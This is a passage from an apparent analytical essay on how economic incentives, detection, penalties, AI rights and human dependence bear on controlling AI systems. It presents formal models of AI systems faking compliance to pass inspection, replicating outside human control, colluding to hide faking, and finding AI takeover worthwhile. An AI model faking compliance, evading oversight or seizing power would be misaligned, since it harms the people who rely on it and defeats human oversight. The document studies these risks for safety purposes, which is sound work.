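Detection helps even when falsification is free. Perez-Richet and Skreta consider a regulator that learns how much a manufacturer falsifies, but not for which cars. Suppose there are 9 clean cars and 27 dirty ones, and approving a clean car does as much good as approving a dirty one does harm. The test grades 6 clean cars green, 3 clean and 3 dirty cars amber, and 24 dirty cars red. Because half the amber cars are clean, the regulator is just willing to approve them, and the manufacturer gets 12 approvals.

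If the manufacturer now makes 9 dirty cars look clean, 6 of them should get green and 3 amber. Half the green cars are then dirty, which is the most the regulator will accept, so it still approves them. But the amber group now contains 3 clean cars and 5 dirty ones (the 3 disguised cars and 2 of the other 18), so the regulator rejects it. The manufacturer again gets 12 approvals, so free falsification has gained it nothing. Disguising fewer cars would get it fewer approvals, and disguising more would make the regulator reject green cars as well.

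In a setting like this one, with only two kinds of car and no reason to make a clean car look dirty, the best test uses many more grades and always gives the regulator at least half the benefit of knowing the truth. The regulator would get the full benefit if it could commit in advance to rejecting everything once it found any falsification.

This suggests that, for an AI overseer, estimating how often a system fakes may be nearly as useful as catching particular fakes. A city that sent engineers to a random sample of bridges could estimate how often reports are faked, and then stop renewing contracts based on borderline reports. But the model assumes a perfect estimate, and a sample would give only a rough one.

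### When punishment falls on honest systems

A harsher penalty can make up for imperfect checks only up to a point, because it also falls on honest systems by mistake. Lo and Zhao's model of AI systems competing to be copied into the next round of deployment shows where that point lies. People inspect the systems and restrict the copying of any that they judge to be serving themselves. The model has four types of system:

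- A *self-directed* system puts everything into its own replication and makes no attempt to hide this.
- A *compliant* system really serves people, which costs it a share c of its copies.
- A *display* system serves itself but pays a share d of its copies to look compliant.
- An *escape* system pays a share x to replicate outside the channels that people control.

Inspectors misjudge self-directed and compliant systems with the same probability, ε. A system that they judge to be self-directed loses a share P of its copies, where P is the penalty. Taking the copies of an unpunished self-directed system as 1, the four types produce on average:

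| Type | Copies in the next round |
|---|---|
| Self-directed | 1 − (1 − ε)P |
| Compliant | (1 − c)(1 − εP) |
| Display | 1 − d |
| Escape | 1 − x |

The type with the most copies eventually dominates. Compliance beats open self-direction when

(1 − c)(1 − εP) > 1 − (1 − ε)P.

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in P gives P(1 − 2ε + cε) > c, so the penalty has to satisfy

P > c/(1 − 2ε + cε).

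For compliance to beat display and escape as well, (1 − c)(1 − εP) has to exceed 1 − d and 1 − x. If d is the smaller of the two costs, this means that

P < (d − c)/(ε(1 − c)).

In Lo and Zhao's example, where c = 0.10, ε = 0.10, d = 0.15 and x = 0.20, the lower limit is 0.10/0.81, or about 0.123, and the upper limit is 0.05/0.09, or about 0.556.

Now suppose that looking compliant gets cheaper. The lower limit stays where it is, because d does not appear in it, while the upper limit falls. The two meet when

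d = c + cε(1 − c)/(1 − 2ε + cε) = 0.10 + 0.009/0.81 ≈ 0.111.

At or below that display cost, no penalty makes compliant systems produce the most copies. Real service costs only 0.10, so control already fails while faking still costs more than real service. Suppose display costs 0.105 and the penalty is 0.13. Display systems then produce 0.895 copies, compliant systems 0.888 and self-directed systems 0.883. Without mistaken penalties, compliant systems would have produced 0.900 and come first. Reducing the penalty to 0.05 removes most of their loss, but self-directed systems then produce 0.955, more than either of the other types.

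Better inspection widens the range of penalties that work, as these figures from the same formulas show:

| Display cost (d) | Penalties that work if ε = 0.10 | Penalties that work if ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.123 to 0.556 | 0.110 to 1 |
| 0.13 | 0.123 to 0.333 | 0.110 to 0.667 |
| 0.12 | 0.123 to 0.222 | 0.110 to 0.444 |
| 0.11 | None | 0.110 to 0.222 |
| 0.104 | None | None |

Halving the error rate lowers the critical display cost from about 0.111 to about 0.105. With no errors, it would be 0.10, the same as the cost of real service. Raising the error rate has a larger effect. If inspectors misjudged more than about 27 percent of systems, no penalty would work even at the original display cost of 0.15.

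The condition for earning once mistaken penalties count, E − F < (q − r) × L, gives the same result. If inspectors never catch a display, q is zero and the condition becomes E + r × L < F, so faking has to cost more than earning by more than the expected loss from mistaken penalties. People cannot solve this by making L very small, because they need the penalty to deter systems that don't bother to pretend.

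### How much detection would change the result

This whole example depends on display never being caught. Lo and Zhao assume that a system that incurs cost d always passes inspection and that one that incurs cost x always avoids the penalty. They also leave out the rewards and shared failures that matter elsewhere in their paper, and they fix each system's type, so a compliant system can't learn to put on a display. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

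The assumption about display is easy to relax. If inspectors catch a display with probability q, it produces (1 − d)(1 − qP) copies on average. Suppose that display, before any penalty, still reduces copying more than real service does, and that inspectors catch it at least as often as they wrongly condemn honest systems. Compliance then produces more copies than display at every penalty. If inspectors wrongly condemn 10 percent of honest systems, catching 10 percent of displays is enough to remove the problem described above.

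Even a free display need not win. With d = 0 and P = 1, which stops a condemned system from being copied at all, compliant systems produce 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 copies and display systems produce 1 − q. Compliance wins if inspectors catch more than 19 percent of displays. At a penalty of 0.5, they would have to catch more than 29 percent. Harsher penalties therefore help again once display carries a real risk, although they continue to harm some honest systems. (At these values compliance also stays ahead of escape, which produces 0.80.)

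So the checks don't have to be very good, but they do have to catch some of the systems that are trying to pass them. Developers who want to estimate q should test their checks on deliberate fakes, because a check that is accurate on systems that make no effort to hide can have a high overall share of correct verdicts and still miss every fake.

People also have to remain able to check. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider what happens when keeping skills that don't depend on AI is a disadvantage in normal times and useful only when AI fails. In their example, keeping these skills reduces people's offspring by 30 percent in a normal generation, real service reduces an AI's copies by 20 percent, and a population in which everyone keeps the skills could impose a 50 percent penalty. The penalty is proportional to the share of people who keep them. Even with inspectors who make no mistakes, it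 exceeds the 20 percent loss from real service only if more than 40 percent of people keep the skills.

Natural selection preserves that much independence only if the chance of a serious AI failure is above 12 percent per human generation. Reaching that threshold takes 13 rounds of AI training and deployment per human generation if each round has a 1 percent chance of failure, and 64 rounds if each has a 0.2 percent chance. More reliable AI can thus weaken control without deceiving anyone, because people have less reason to keep the skills that control depends on.

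Human institutions don't have to follow natural selection, and Lo and Zhao suggest they may need to preserve more independence than individual incentives would support. For the city with the bridges, this would mean paying engineers to keep inspecting through many years of finding nothing wrong.

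## The case that repeated dealing makes honest service pay

People can rely on fewer checks if a system has more to lose when it is caught cheating. Threats alone may not achieve this. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that further penalties hardly deter a system that already expects its owner to shut it down. The alternative is to give the system future dealings that it would value, as a plumber values regular customers. On this view, repeated dealing can make L, the loss on detection, so large that even weak checks keep a system honest.

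### What future business is worth

Suppose a city hires the same system every month to inspect a bridge. Let m be the system's margin, which is what it gains from an honest job after costs. Let d now be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the system values the next round compared with this one. If d is 0.95, a margin of 10 next month is worth 9.5 today, and the one after that is worth 9.025. If the city never rehires a system that it has caught faking, detection costs the system all its later margins:

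L = dm + d²m + d³m + … = dm/(1 − d).

Honest service therefore pays when

E − F ≤ q × dm/(1 − d).

The same condition applies to a system that fakes every month until someone catches it. Let s be the saving, E − F. Honest service forever is worth m/(1 − d). Faking brings in m + s each month, but the system reaches the next month only with probability 1 − q, so faking is worth (m + s)/(1 − d(1 − q)). Honest service is worth at least as much as faking when s ≤ q × dm/(1 − d).

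The strong system in the first invented example saved 15 by faking. With m = 10 and d = 0.95, it would lose 190 on detection, so a detection chance of about 0.08 is enough to keep it honest. The city can impose this loss just by no longer buying from the system. A customer usually loses little by doing that, so the threat is easier to believe than some of the punishments in Thompson's model of stolen zinc.

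But the loss is this large only if the system expects a long future:

| Further rounds | Loss on detection | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| No end | 190 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 27.1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 9.5 | Even certainty is not enough |

Uncertainty about being replaced has a similar effect. If the city has a 20 percent chance of replacing the system each month, d falls from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The system then loses only about 32 if detected, and the city needs a detection chance of 0.47. A developer that often replaces its models therefore weakens the models' reason to be honest.

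### Paying more than the job costs

The seller's margin also has to be large enough. Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) uses this to explain why sellers keep promises that no court enforces. In the model, buyers can judge quality only after they buy, but they then tell one another, so a seller who cheats loses all its later sales. If the price only covers the cost of good quality, the seller loses no profit when those sales disappear. Buyers therefore have to pay a premium, and the future premiums have to be worth at least as much as the seller would save by supplying something worse. Buyers who understand this will distrust prices too low to include such a premium.

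Rearranging the condition gives the smallest margin that keeps the system honest:

m ≥ (E − F)(1 − d)/(qd).

Repeated dealing can make up for poor detection, but the margin the city has to pay rises quickly as detection becomes less likely. With a saving of 15 and d = 0.95, the margin is about 0.8 per job if detection is certain, 7.9 if the chance of detection is 10 percent, and 39.5 if it is 2 percent. An honest inspection costs this system 20, so at 2 percent the city would pay nearly 60 for it.

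Klein and Leffler argue that sellers compete for a price premium by spending on things that would be worthless if they lost their customers, such as brand advertising, rather than by undercutting each other. This spending uses up the profit from the premium, but a seller who cheats still loses that investment. The argument fits an AI company better than its model, because the company owns the brand and keeps the margin. The model has its own reason to be honest only if it receives some of the benefit, or if the company trains it to protect the company's name.

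### Sharing a law instead of values

Hanson, in *Prefer Law to Values*, compares choosing which AIs to build with choosing a country to move to. You would look for a place where people wanted your skills, sold good things cheaply and didn't rob you. You would care much less about how they answered a survey of their values. Hanson thinks that if AIs aren't vastly more capable than people and get what they want mainly by voluntary exchange, it doesn't much matter what they want.

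Once AIs are vastly more capable, people will have few skills to sell. Hanson compares them to retirees choosing a country, who most need its inhabitants to respect their property. He expects people to live comfortably if the AIs use the same law with them as among themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argues that modest savings could support many descendants as long as property rights stay secure. *Chalmers Reply #2* considers trying to prove that AI systems, and every system they go on to build, will have benign values. Hanson thinks it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to keep particular loyalties.

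In retirement, other AIs replace human customers as the deterrent against an AI robbing people. They might stop trusting an AI that does so, or punish it to protect their own property.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting, also expects AIs to have better options than theft. If they could own property, they could sell their labour and buy what they wanted. A more capable AI would earn higher wages, so capability would raise the return on lawful work as well as on crime. A takeover could fail, or somebody could expose the plan before it began, and each ally the plan needs makes exposure more likely. Barnett adds that AIs will eventually become obsolete too, so they have reason to oppose a rule that lets newcomers take their predecessors' wealth.

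Critics object that one AI could rob one person without noticeably changing that rule. Barnett replies that ordinary law enforcement deals with single thefts, whereas AIs would have to decide jointly to take all human wealth. But AIs might jointly adopt a rule that protects obsolete AIs and excludes people, much as people protect pensioners' savings while clearing animals off their land. Barnett answers that animals can't make contracts or share a legal system with us, whereas people can do both with AIs.

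That makes a shared law possible, but AIs also need a reason to keep it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, whose author had doubted Hanson's claim before partly accepting it, argues that those with the power to take human property would do so if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of what its owner might produce with it. Retired people may produce very little, so nearly all their protection has to come from the cost of stealing. Most of that cost would have to be the damage to a law that the AIs also need.

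### Many small trades in place of one fight

Salib and Goldstein give the argument from trade a formal model. They treat humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. To attack means to disempower the other side permanently, and for people that includes shutting down or retraining a misaligned AI. Each side's payoffs are:

| | If the other side attacks | If the other side doesn't |
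|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a payoff of 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (AXRP, 2025), Salib stresses that both sides can know this and still be unable to reach peace.

Humans and AIs can't secure peace by signing a contract, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as a vaccine design in return for some computing time. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. At present, an AI's owner can lawfully take whatever the AI earns. In their model, each completed trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, which is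 more than a successful attack would bring.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that it would generally just increase the number of trades required. That is true only if the discount between trades is very small. With a discount factor of d, an endless series of trades worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. At d = 0.95 the present value is 60, so no number of trades would reach 5,000. The argument can still hold if trades are frequent. With one trade a day, a d of 0.9994 corresponds to a discount of about 20 percent a year.

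The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000 regardless of when the attack happens, as if the attacker had to give back its earlier earnings. A real attacker might keep them. Past trade would then offer no protection, so future trade would always have to be worth more than an attack.

War is still possible even when future trade is valuable. If you expect the other side to attack, attacking brings you 1,000 and trading brings you nothing. When peaceful trade is worth 5,001, you have to be 99.9 percent sure that the other side will be peaceful before you prefer to trade. When it is worth 10,000, you only need to think the chance is above one in six. Salib and Goldstein recognise that peace and war are both stable outcomes. They suggest granting AIs rights early, while AIs are still too weak to be a threat. People would then be giving up control they could have kept, which makes their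 peaceful intentions easier to believe.

Rights also allow milder penalties. An AI that owns something can pay damages, and a court can bar it from certain kinds of business, as it might bar a dishonest lawyer from practising. People could then set L to fit the offence instead of having only the threat of shutdown.

### Leaving less to gain by cheating

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* details how developers could satisfy an AI's easily met wants until they catch it misbehaving. The AI would then have less to gain by misbehaving and more to lose if caught. For example, if an AI wants a high score, developers can give it one without changing the deployed model. The post compares such wants to hunger, which good people feel too, but which would lead almost anyone to steal if they had no honest way to eat.

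In the foggy bridges example, an honest report scored 7 out of 10, so inventing figures gave a higher expected score unless the chance of detection was above 30 percent. Suppose developers gave 9.9 to any report they didn't find dishonest and kept the last 0.1 as a bonus for a complete one. A detection chance just above 1 percent would then be enough to make honesty the better choice. The higher score works like Klein and Leffler's premium, but takes almost no money to provide.

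To find the right payment, Redwood Research would offer the AI choices between a guaranteed reward and a gamble, looking for a reward that the AI values as much as a 99 percent chance of the best outcome that is cheap to provide. If all its unintended wants were cheap to satisfy, the AI would try to take over only if it thought its chance of success was higher than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would pay. An AI that was 90 percent confident of payment would need to think its chance of success was above 89 percent.

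The post gives several reasons for caution. If 90 percent of an AI's unintended motivation is easy to satisfy and the rest is a desire for power, satisfying the easy part may leave the desire for power as the main influence on its behavior. A satisfied AI might also put less effort into its work, though developers could test for this and perhaps train it away. Developers also have to know what the AI wants, and in the post's trial of a version of the procedure, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having such preferences.

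### When the last round comes

Repeated dealing gives a system no reason to be honest in its last round. Suppose the city announces that a new model will take over the inspections in January. December's report can't win the old model more work, so the city should expect it to fake that report and refuse to hire it for December. November is then the last month, and the same reasoning applies. A known end date can therefore rule out hiring the model in every earlier month too. Salib and Goldstein's peaceful outcome likewise requires that the number of trades isn't fixed in advance.

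The city can keep the replacement date uncertain, though a high risk of replacement also weakens deterrence, as the 20 percent example showed. Or it can hold back some of the pay. Suppose it withholds 50 until its engineers have checked the final report. If they have a 30 percent chance of exposing a fabrication, faking loses the system 0.3 × 50 = 15 on average, which cancels the saving. This works only if the system has a preference that can still be satisfied after it is replaced. Redwood Research mentions that existing models may prefer not to be retired, or to keep a public voice through a blog, and developers could satisfy those preferences at that point.

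An AI strong enough to win a war against people can choose when to end its repeated dealings with them. Salib and Goldstein consider a war between the two that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. War is then worth 40 percent of the total to each side, so each prefers any peaceful split that gives it more. But if the AI had a 95 percent chance of winning, war would be worth 76 percent to it and 4 percent to people. Both sides could still gain from a deal, but people would have to accept less than 24 percent.

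Salib and Goldstein agree that trade can't restrain an AI that could win a war against humans with almost no losses and needed nothing from people, but they expect that only an extraordinarily powerful AI could reach that position. To delay this, the law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. The penalty would depend on how much closer a violation brought the AI to being ungovernable, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. People could also keep war damaging for AIs with an off switch that sometimes works, or with a system that cripples the production of advanced chips in an emergency.

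People can't be sure from good behaviour alone which kind of AI they are dealing with. An AI that plans to seize power later has a strong reason to trade honestly until then, so years of good service are much weaker evidence of what it will do once it can win.

### New names and shared reputations

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies online communities where anyone with a bad reputation can return under a new name. A member caught faking can then lose no more than the cost of starting again. If starting again costs 5 and faking saves 15, the member gains from faking even when detection is certain.

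Communities can respond by distrusting newcomers until they have behaved well for a while. If a new inspection system earns no margin for its first three rounds, losing an established name costs 27.1, as it would with three rounds left, and the required detection chance is again 0.55. But honest newcomers bear the same cost. Friedman and Resnick show that when names are free, a community can't do substantially better. They suggest charging for names, or giving each person a single name they can't replace, with cryptography to hide who holds it.

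With AI, it isn't obvious who should get the single name. Salib and Goldstein argue that copies of a system with identical goals, if they can coordinate, are best described as one decision-maker. Suppose customers treat 1,000 copies as one seller, and the copies care about each other's business. One detected fake would cost them 1,000 × 190 = 190,000, so a detection chance of about 0.00008 would deter any one copy from faking alone. But a mistaken accusation would cost them just as much, and customers who relied on all 1,000 copies might be afraid to dismiss them.

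If each copy cares only about its own business, a shared reputation can give it less reason to be honest than if customers judged it separately. A copy still loses 190 when customers catch it cheating, but it now also loses 190 when they catch any of the others, so it expects to lose its business sooner.

The same question arises when a new version replaces an old one. Customers may judge the new version by the old one's reputation, but this deters the old version from cheating only if it cares how its successor does. The company usually does care, and its name can last through many versions, so it may have a reason to check the final reports of a model that no longer has its own reason to report honestly.

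### Whether people keep their side

The system's margin also depends on people paying what they promised. Suppose the city offers 30 for an inspection that costs the system 20. If the system is only 90 percent confident of being paid, its expected margin falls from 10 to 7, and the required detection chance rises from 0.08 to 0.11. At two-thirds confidence, its expected margin is zero, so it would lose nothing by being caught and dropped.

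An AI has good reasons to doubt promises made to it. Current law lets people and companies break those promises without penalty. Redwood Research adds that developers have so much influence over what an AI believes that it could reasonably suspect them of planting its memory of past payments. Developers may also stop paying once they no longer need the AI's trust.

Courts would help with broken promises if AIs had the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. Redwood Research recommends that developers keep even the promises they make in experiments, and set up systems that make their commitments more credible. When Claude chose a charity donation in one of the trials, the donation was made. Paying the AI immediately, in a form that nobody can take back, would leave it with less to doubt. But the city wanted to hold back pay so that the last report would be honest. An independent party could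 hold the money for both of them, if the AI had reason to trust that party.

### AIs that protect one another

Other AIs may help detect faking or help hide it. Suppose ten AI systems handle each bridge report, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing a fabrication. The chance that at least one exposes it is about 40 percent, five times what the city needs in the basic example. If the ten are copies that all make the same choice, the chance is only 5 percent, which is less than the city needs.

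Repeated dealing can also sustain a conspiracy. AIs that work together every day can reward silence and refuse to help informers, so the prospect of losing future cooperation deters reporting, just as the prospect of losing future business deters faking. The city could rotate the AIs so that the same ones seldom meet again, and reward reports that prove true. The reward would have to be worth more to an informer than whatever the group could withhold.

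Hanson's proposal faces the same danger on a larger scale. A reader commenting on *Prefer Law to Values* objects that a shared law must include effective ways to stop power from centralising. The reader thinks fair markets might survive among many AIs that compete and hold one another to account, but not under a single dominant power. If the AIs able to enforce the law all side with the thief, a retired human has no way to get it enforced.

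## The case that dependence on humans matters more than honesty

If no AI will enforce the law for a retired human, that person is safe only while some AI still needs something from people. On this view, how long AI systems need people matters more than whether those systems are honest. An honest AI that needs nothing from people gains nothing by serving them, while a dishonest one that needs their work has a reason at least to keep them working.

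L, the loss on detection, consists mostly of things people can stop supplying, so it shrinks as an AI system finds substitutes for them. The saving from faking also stops mattering, because a system that doesn't need something people supply has no reason to earn it or fake it.

### Losing the power to punish

Thompson uses the model of stolen zinc to examine how far an AI's dependence on people protects them, removing their other advantages one at a time. In every version, the AI gives no weight to their welfare.

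At first, people can still punish theft by fining the AI, limiting its electricity and computing power, or keeping a deposit it has posted. As long as that threat is believable, the AI buys its zinc instead of stealing it. People leave smaller thefts unpunished, much as societies tolerate some crime.

Next, the AI becomes too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control the neighbouring regions. If it steals everything, people move part of their zinc production to a rival's region and never bring it back. The AI can avoid this by "skimming", or taking little enough that people prefer to stay. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for human producers by robbing them less.

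If an AI's rivals disappear or collude with it, people have nowhere else to go. They can still produce less, and they will if the AI leaves them no reason to produce. A dominant AI has what the economist Mancur Olson called an "encompassing interest" in the people it rules, because its future income depends on their future output. If it is patient enough, it does better to tax them than to take everything they have.

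Suppose that stealing everything brings the AI 100 once and 20 in every later round, while restrained taking brings it 40 in every round. With a discount factor of d, restraint is worth 40/(1 − d) and theft is worth 100 + 20d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good when

d ≥ (100 − 40)/(100 − 20) = 0.75.

If people kept producing enough after the theft for the AI to take 35 a round, the threshold would rise to 60/65, or about 0.92.

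| Discount factor | Restraint | Theft, then 20 a round | Theft, then 35 a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80 | 120 | 135 |
| 0.75 | 160 | 160 | 205 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 280 | 415 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 480 | 765 |

So people who go on working hard after a robbery are less well protected than people who give up. If the AI could still take 40 a round afterwards, it would rob them however patient it was.

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. But an AI that expects a rival to displace it soon has little reason to look after people for the rival's benefit.

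In the last version, the AI also has only one chance to deal with people. They respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves so little to steal that the AI would do better to ignore them. If it wants more zinc, it has to pay before they produce any. Suppose a delivery it has paid for is worth 30 to the AI when it arrives, and ignoring people is worth 24. The AI pays in advance if its discount factor for the wait is at least 24/30 = 0.8. People then deliver, because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

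The threat to produce nothing extra is believable, because nobody wants to make zinc that will be stolen. But it works only if the AI can't force people to work. This version of the model leaves out forced labor, which Thompson discusses separately as a form of rule by a dominant AI. A patient AI that enslaved people would give them food, healthcare and education if that raised their output over time.

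### Survival without a say

Once punishment has failed, Thompson's AI buys only when payment is due in advance. With rivals around, or with people trapped, it takes and never trades, however patient it is. If buying zinc netted the AI 15 a round, buying would be worth 15/(1 − d), which is less than the 40/(1 − d) it gets from taking at every discount factor d.

Thompson's conclusion about catastrophe is fairly hopeful, because the worst outcome requires punishment, escape and patience all to fail together. But the result is a poor way to keep an AI responsive to people. A café has to notice when its customers switch to tea, because they can take their money elsewhere. An AI that taxes miners only has to notice what keeps them mining. It would respond to a famine, but have no reason to care whether the miners wanted a different school or a say in where the next mine goes.

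Rival AIs restore a little human influence, since people can move to the region where the AI treats them best. A dominant AI might also limit itself if people would then invest more. For instance, it might fix its tax rate or promise a fair hearing before it takes anything. But it would choose those limits to suit itself and could drop them once the extra output no longer justified them.

All this assumes that the AI wants human output. Thompson considers an AI that doesn't, and that harms people only through side effects such as pollution. People might then pay it to be more careful, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to offer. But it would be hard to persuade the AI this way if it had no use for anything people own or make.

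### Comparative advantage

One reply is that even a vastly superior AI will want human output, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can refine 100 tonnes of zinc in an hour, but only by giving up engineering work it values at 1,000. Each tonne then costs it 10 in lost engineering work. If a person will refine a tonne for 6, the AI gains by paying them to do it, even if they take a week. Thompson uses this argument to explain why a dominant AI would have human output to tax.

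The argument shows that both sides can gain from a trade, but not that people can live on what they earn. Suppose the AI can run another copy of itself, including a refinery, for 50 an hour. Refining a tonne now costs it 0.5, so nobody can charge more than that. If people need 2 for food and shelter while they refine a tonne, they can't live on the work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms can replicate AI workers for the price of the computing power, whereas human expertise takes years to develop. They also warn that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, which would raise the cost of living just as wages fell.

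Comparative advantage therefore protects people best while computing power is scarce and every copy of the AI has something more valuable to do. But it doesn't explain why the AI would pay people. It gives Thompson's dominant AI a reason to let people refine the zinc, but the AI still takes the zinc without paying for it.

### When patience favours a fight

Patience, which protects people in Thompson's model, endangers them in Saklakov's (2026). *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* considers an AI that earns a reward of 1 each round until people shut it down, which they do with a fixed probability each round. The AI can instead spend a round taking over, at some loss to itself, after which nobody can shut it down.

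If an AI has a discount factor of 0.99 and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown each round, cooperating is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25. Taking over is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99, minus any further losses from the takeover. The AI would therefore give up as much as 48.75 rounds of income to be rid of human control. If it lost only the round spent on the takeover, any AI with a discount factor above about 0.91 would attempt one at that shutdown risk. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would not, even with a 50 percent chance of shutdown each round.

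The two models give different results because their assumptions about the AI's income differ. Thompson's AI loses income when it mistreats people, since they produce the zinc. Saklakov's AI earns as much after the takeover as before, and the takeover always succeeds. If Saklakov's AI could earn only half as much without people, taking over would be worth at most 49.5, and cooperating would be worth slightly more. A takeover with a 50 percent chance of success would have the same value if failure left the AI with nothing.

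However, only very deep dependence restrains a more patient AI. At a discount factor of 0.999, cooperating is worth about 91 and a takeover that loses the AI no income is worth 999, so it would gain from taking over even if it lost 90 percent of its income. This is because a 1 percent risk of shutdown each round makes shutdown almost certain in the long run. If people cut the risk to 0.1 percent, cooperating would be worth about 500 and losing half its income would again be enough to deter the AI, though people would then be using the off switch a tenth as often.

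Saklakov argues that if an AI would gain from a takeover, or even break even, people who understood this would shut it down first, so no stable peace would be possible. Saklakov's solution is alignment, meaning an AI for which harming people is itself a very large loss. Deep enough dependence on humans could also make a takeover a net loss for the AI, without changing its goals.

### Rescue as a reason to serve

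So far, dependence has given the AI a reason to spare people but hardly any reason to serve them. Lo and Zhao describe families of AI systems that can all fail together. People prefer to restore the copies that have served them, which gives the AI a reason to serve people. The AI doesn't have to understand this, because families that leave more copies become more common anyway.

Let v be the chance of such a failure in each round of training and deployment. Serving people costs a copy a share c of the new copies it would otherwise finance. In the simplest case, people restore every copy that served them and no others, and the family can't restore itself. If a share f of the family's copies serve people, only that share can recover from a failure, while in a normal round the family's growth is proportional to 1 − cf. Its long-run growth therefore depends on

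v × log f + (1 − v) × log(1 − cf).

This is highest when v/f = (1 − v)c/(1 − cf), which simplifies to f = v/c.

If the chance of failure is 2 percent and service reduces growth by 10 percent, the best share is 0.02/0.10 = 20 percent. A family that never served anyone would grow faster in normal rounds but disappear at the first failure. Natural selection therefore favours families that serve only as much as they need to insure against failure.

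Lo and Zhao's Theorem 1 covers the case where people make mistakes and the family can partly look after itself. Let a be people's targeting accuracy, so that they restore a copy that served them with probability a and one that didn't with probability 1 − a. Let b be the family's own capacity to restore its copies, as a fraction of what people provide. If people give no rewards in normal rounds, the share of copies that serve is

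v/c − (1 − v)(1 − a)/(2a − 1) − (1 − v)b/(2a − 1),

or zero if this is negative. Lo and Zhao call the three terms the hedge, leakage and substitution. Leakage is the rescue that self-serving copies get by mistake, and substitution is the rescue that the family provides for itself.

With a targeting accuracy of 95 percent, leakage is 0.98 × 0.05/0.90, or about 5.4 percentage points, which reduces the share from 20 percent to about 15 percent. Each further percentage point of b removes another 0.98/0.90, or about 1.1 points. Service therefore disappears altogether when

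b = (0.90 × 0.02)/(0.98 × 0.10) − 0.05 ≈ 0.13.

Even with perfect targeting, the limit is only about 0.20. A family that can provide 13 percent as much recovery as people can is still far from independent, yet natural selection no longer favours serving people at all.

The same formula suggests that dependence can't replace checking. If people rescue copies regardless of how they behaved, the AI gains nothing from service, however badly it needs rescuing. At these values, people have to judge correctly about 86 percent of the time before any service is worthwhile for the AI, even if the family can't restore itself at all.

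Regular rewards work much better than rescue. Suppose people also give extra resources, such as hardware, data or capital, in normal rounds to the copies they judge to be serving them. If they judge correctly 95 percent of the time, a reward worth about 11 percent of a copy's normal output (0.10/0.90) makes full service the best strategy, however well the family can restore itself. This is ordinary exchange again, and it lasts only while people control resources that the AI can use.

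The pressure also acts slowly. In simulations of what happens after direct human control ends, populations of AI systems took a median of 600 to 2,200 rounds of training and deployment to approach the favoured share. Developers would redesign the systems many times in that period, and their choices could easily outweigh the pressure.

### How the need wears away

AI systems may come to need rescue less without anyone intending it. A family can put resources into its own backups instead of into service. In the example, giving up 10 percent of a copy's output to serve people raises its chance of rescue by 90 percentage points, or nine points for each percent of output. Once backups improve the chance of recovery by more than that for the same output, the favoured amount of service drops straight to zero instead of declining gradually.

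Growth has a similar effect when people can do only a limited amount of repair work. If the number of AI systems triples, each gets a third as much help, so a family's own capacity can rise from 5 to 15 percent of the human contribution. That exceeds the 13 percent limit, even though the family's technology hasn't improved. Lo and Zhao show that the loss of service eventually becomes permanent if the AI population can keep growing without human help.

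Even when some service to people survives, it may be too little. In one of Lo and Zhao's illustrations, about a third of AI activity has to benefit people for the human population to keep growing once AI is everywhere, so a favoured share of 20 percent is not enough. If the AI can't recover from failures without people, a shrinking human population does less repair work, failures then shrink the AI population too, and the human population recovers. Total dependence therefore prevents the AI from wiping people out, but it doesn't make the AI serve them any better.

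If the AI can recover alone, luck may decide whether people thrive or decline. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, varying only when failures occurred. In 52 percent of them, AI service reached the required level within ten human generations, and from then on it and human growth reinforced each other. When failures were too rare early on, the AI population could grow too quickly, and the human population declined towards zero.

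### Who pays for the judging

Finding out which AI systems deserve rescue takes effort. Lo and Zhao compare people who make this effort with people who help AI systems at random. Both groups benefit if the AI serves everyone better, but only the first group makes the effort. When the two groups share the benefit equally, the first always does worse, and natural selection eliminates it.

Reserving some of the benefit for people who judge carefully may not be enough. In the example, if careful people are right 95 percent of the time and everyone else is right half the time, overall accuracy reaches 86 percent only if at least 79 percent of people are careful. Below that, the AI provides no service and careful judging benefits no one. Once enough people are careful, judging carefully can be worth the effort if the private benefit is large enough, but a society that starts with too few careful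 people may never get there.

Human evolution is far too slow to settle this, but the free-riding problem arises without it. A customer deciding whether to spend an evening testing a chatbot already faces it, since most of the benefit of a careful report goes to other customers. Public institutions exist partly to solve such problems. A city, for example, can pay its bridge engineers out of taxes. Lo and Zhao accept that institutions could change their result. The result is a warning about leaving the judging to individuals, as most ratings of AI systems do.

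### Institutions that stop needing people

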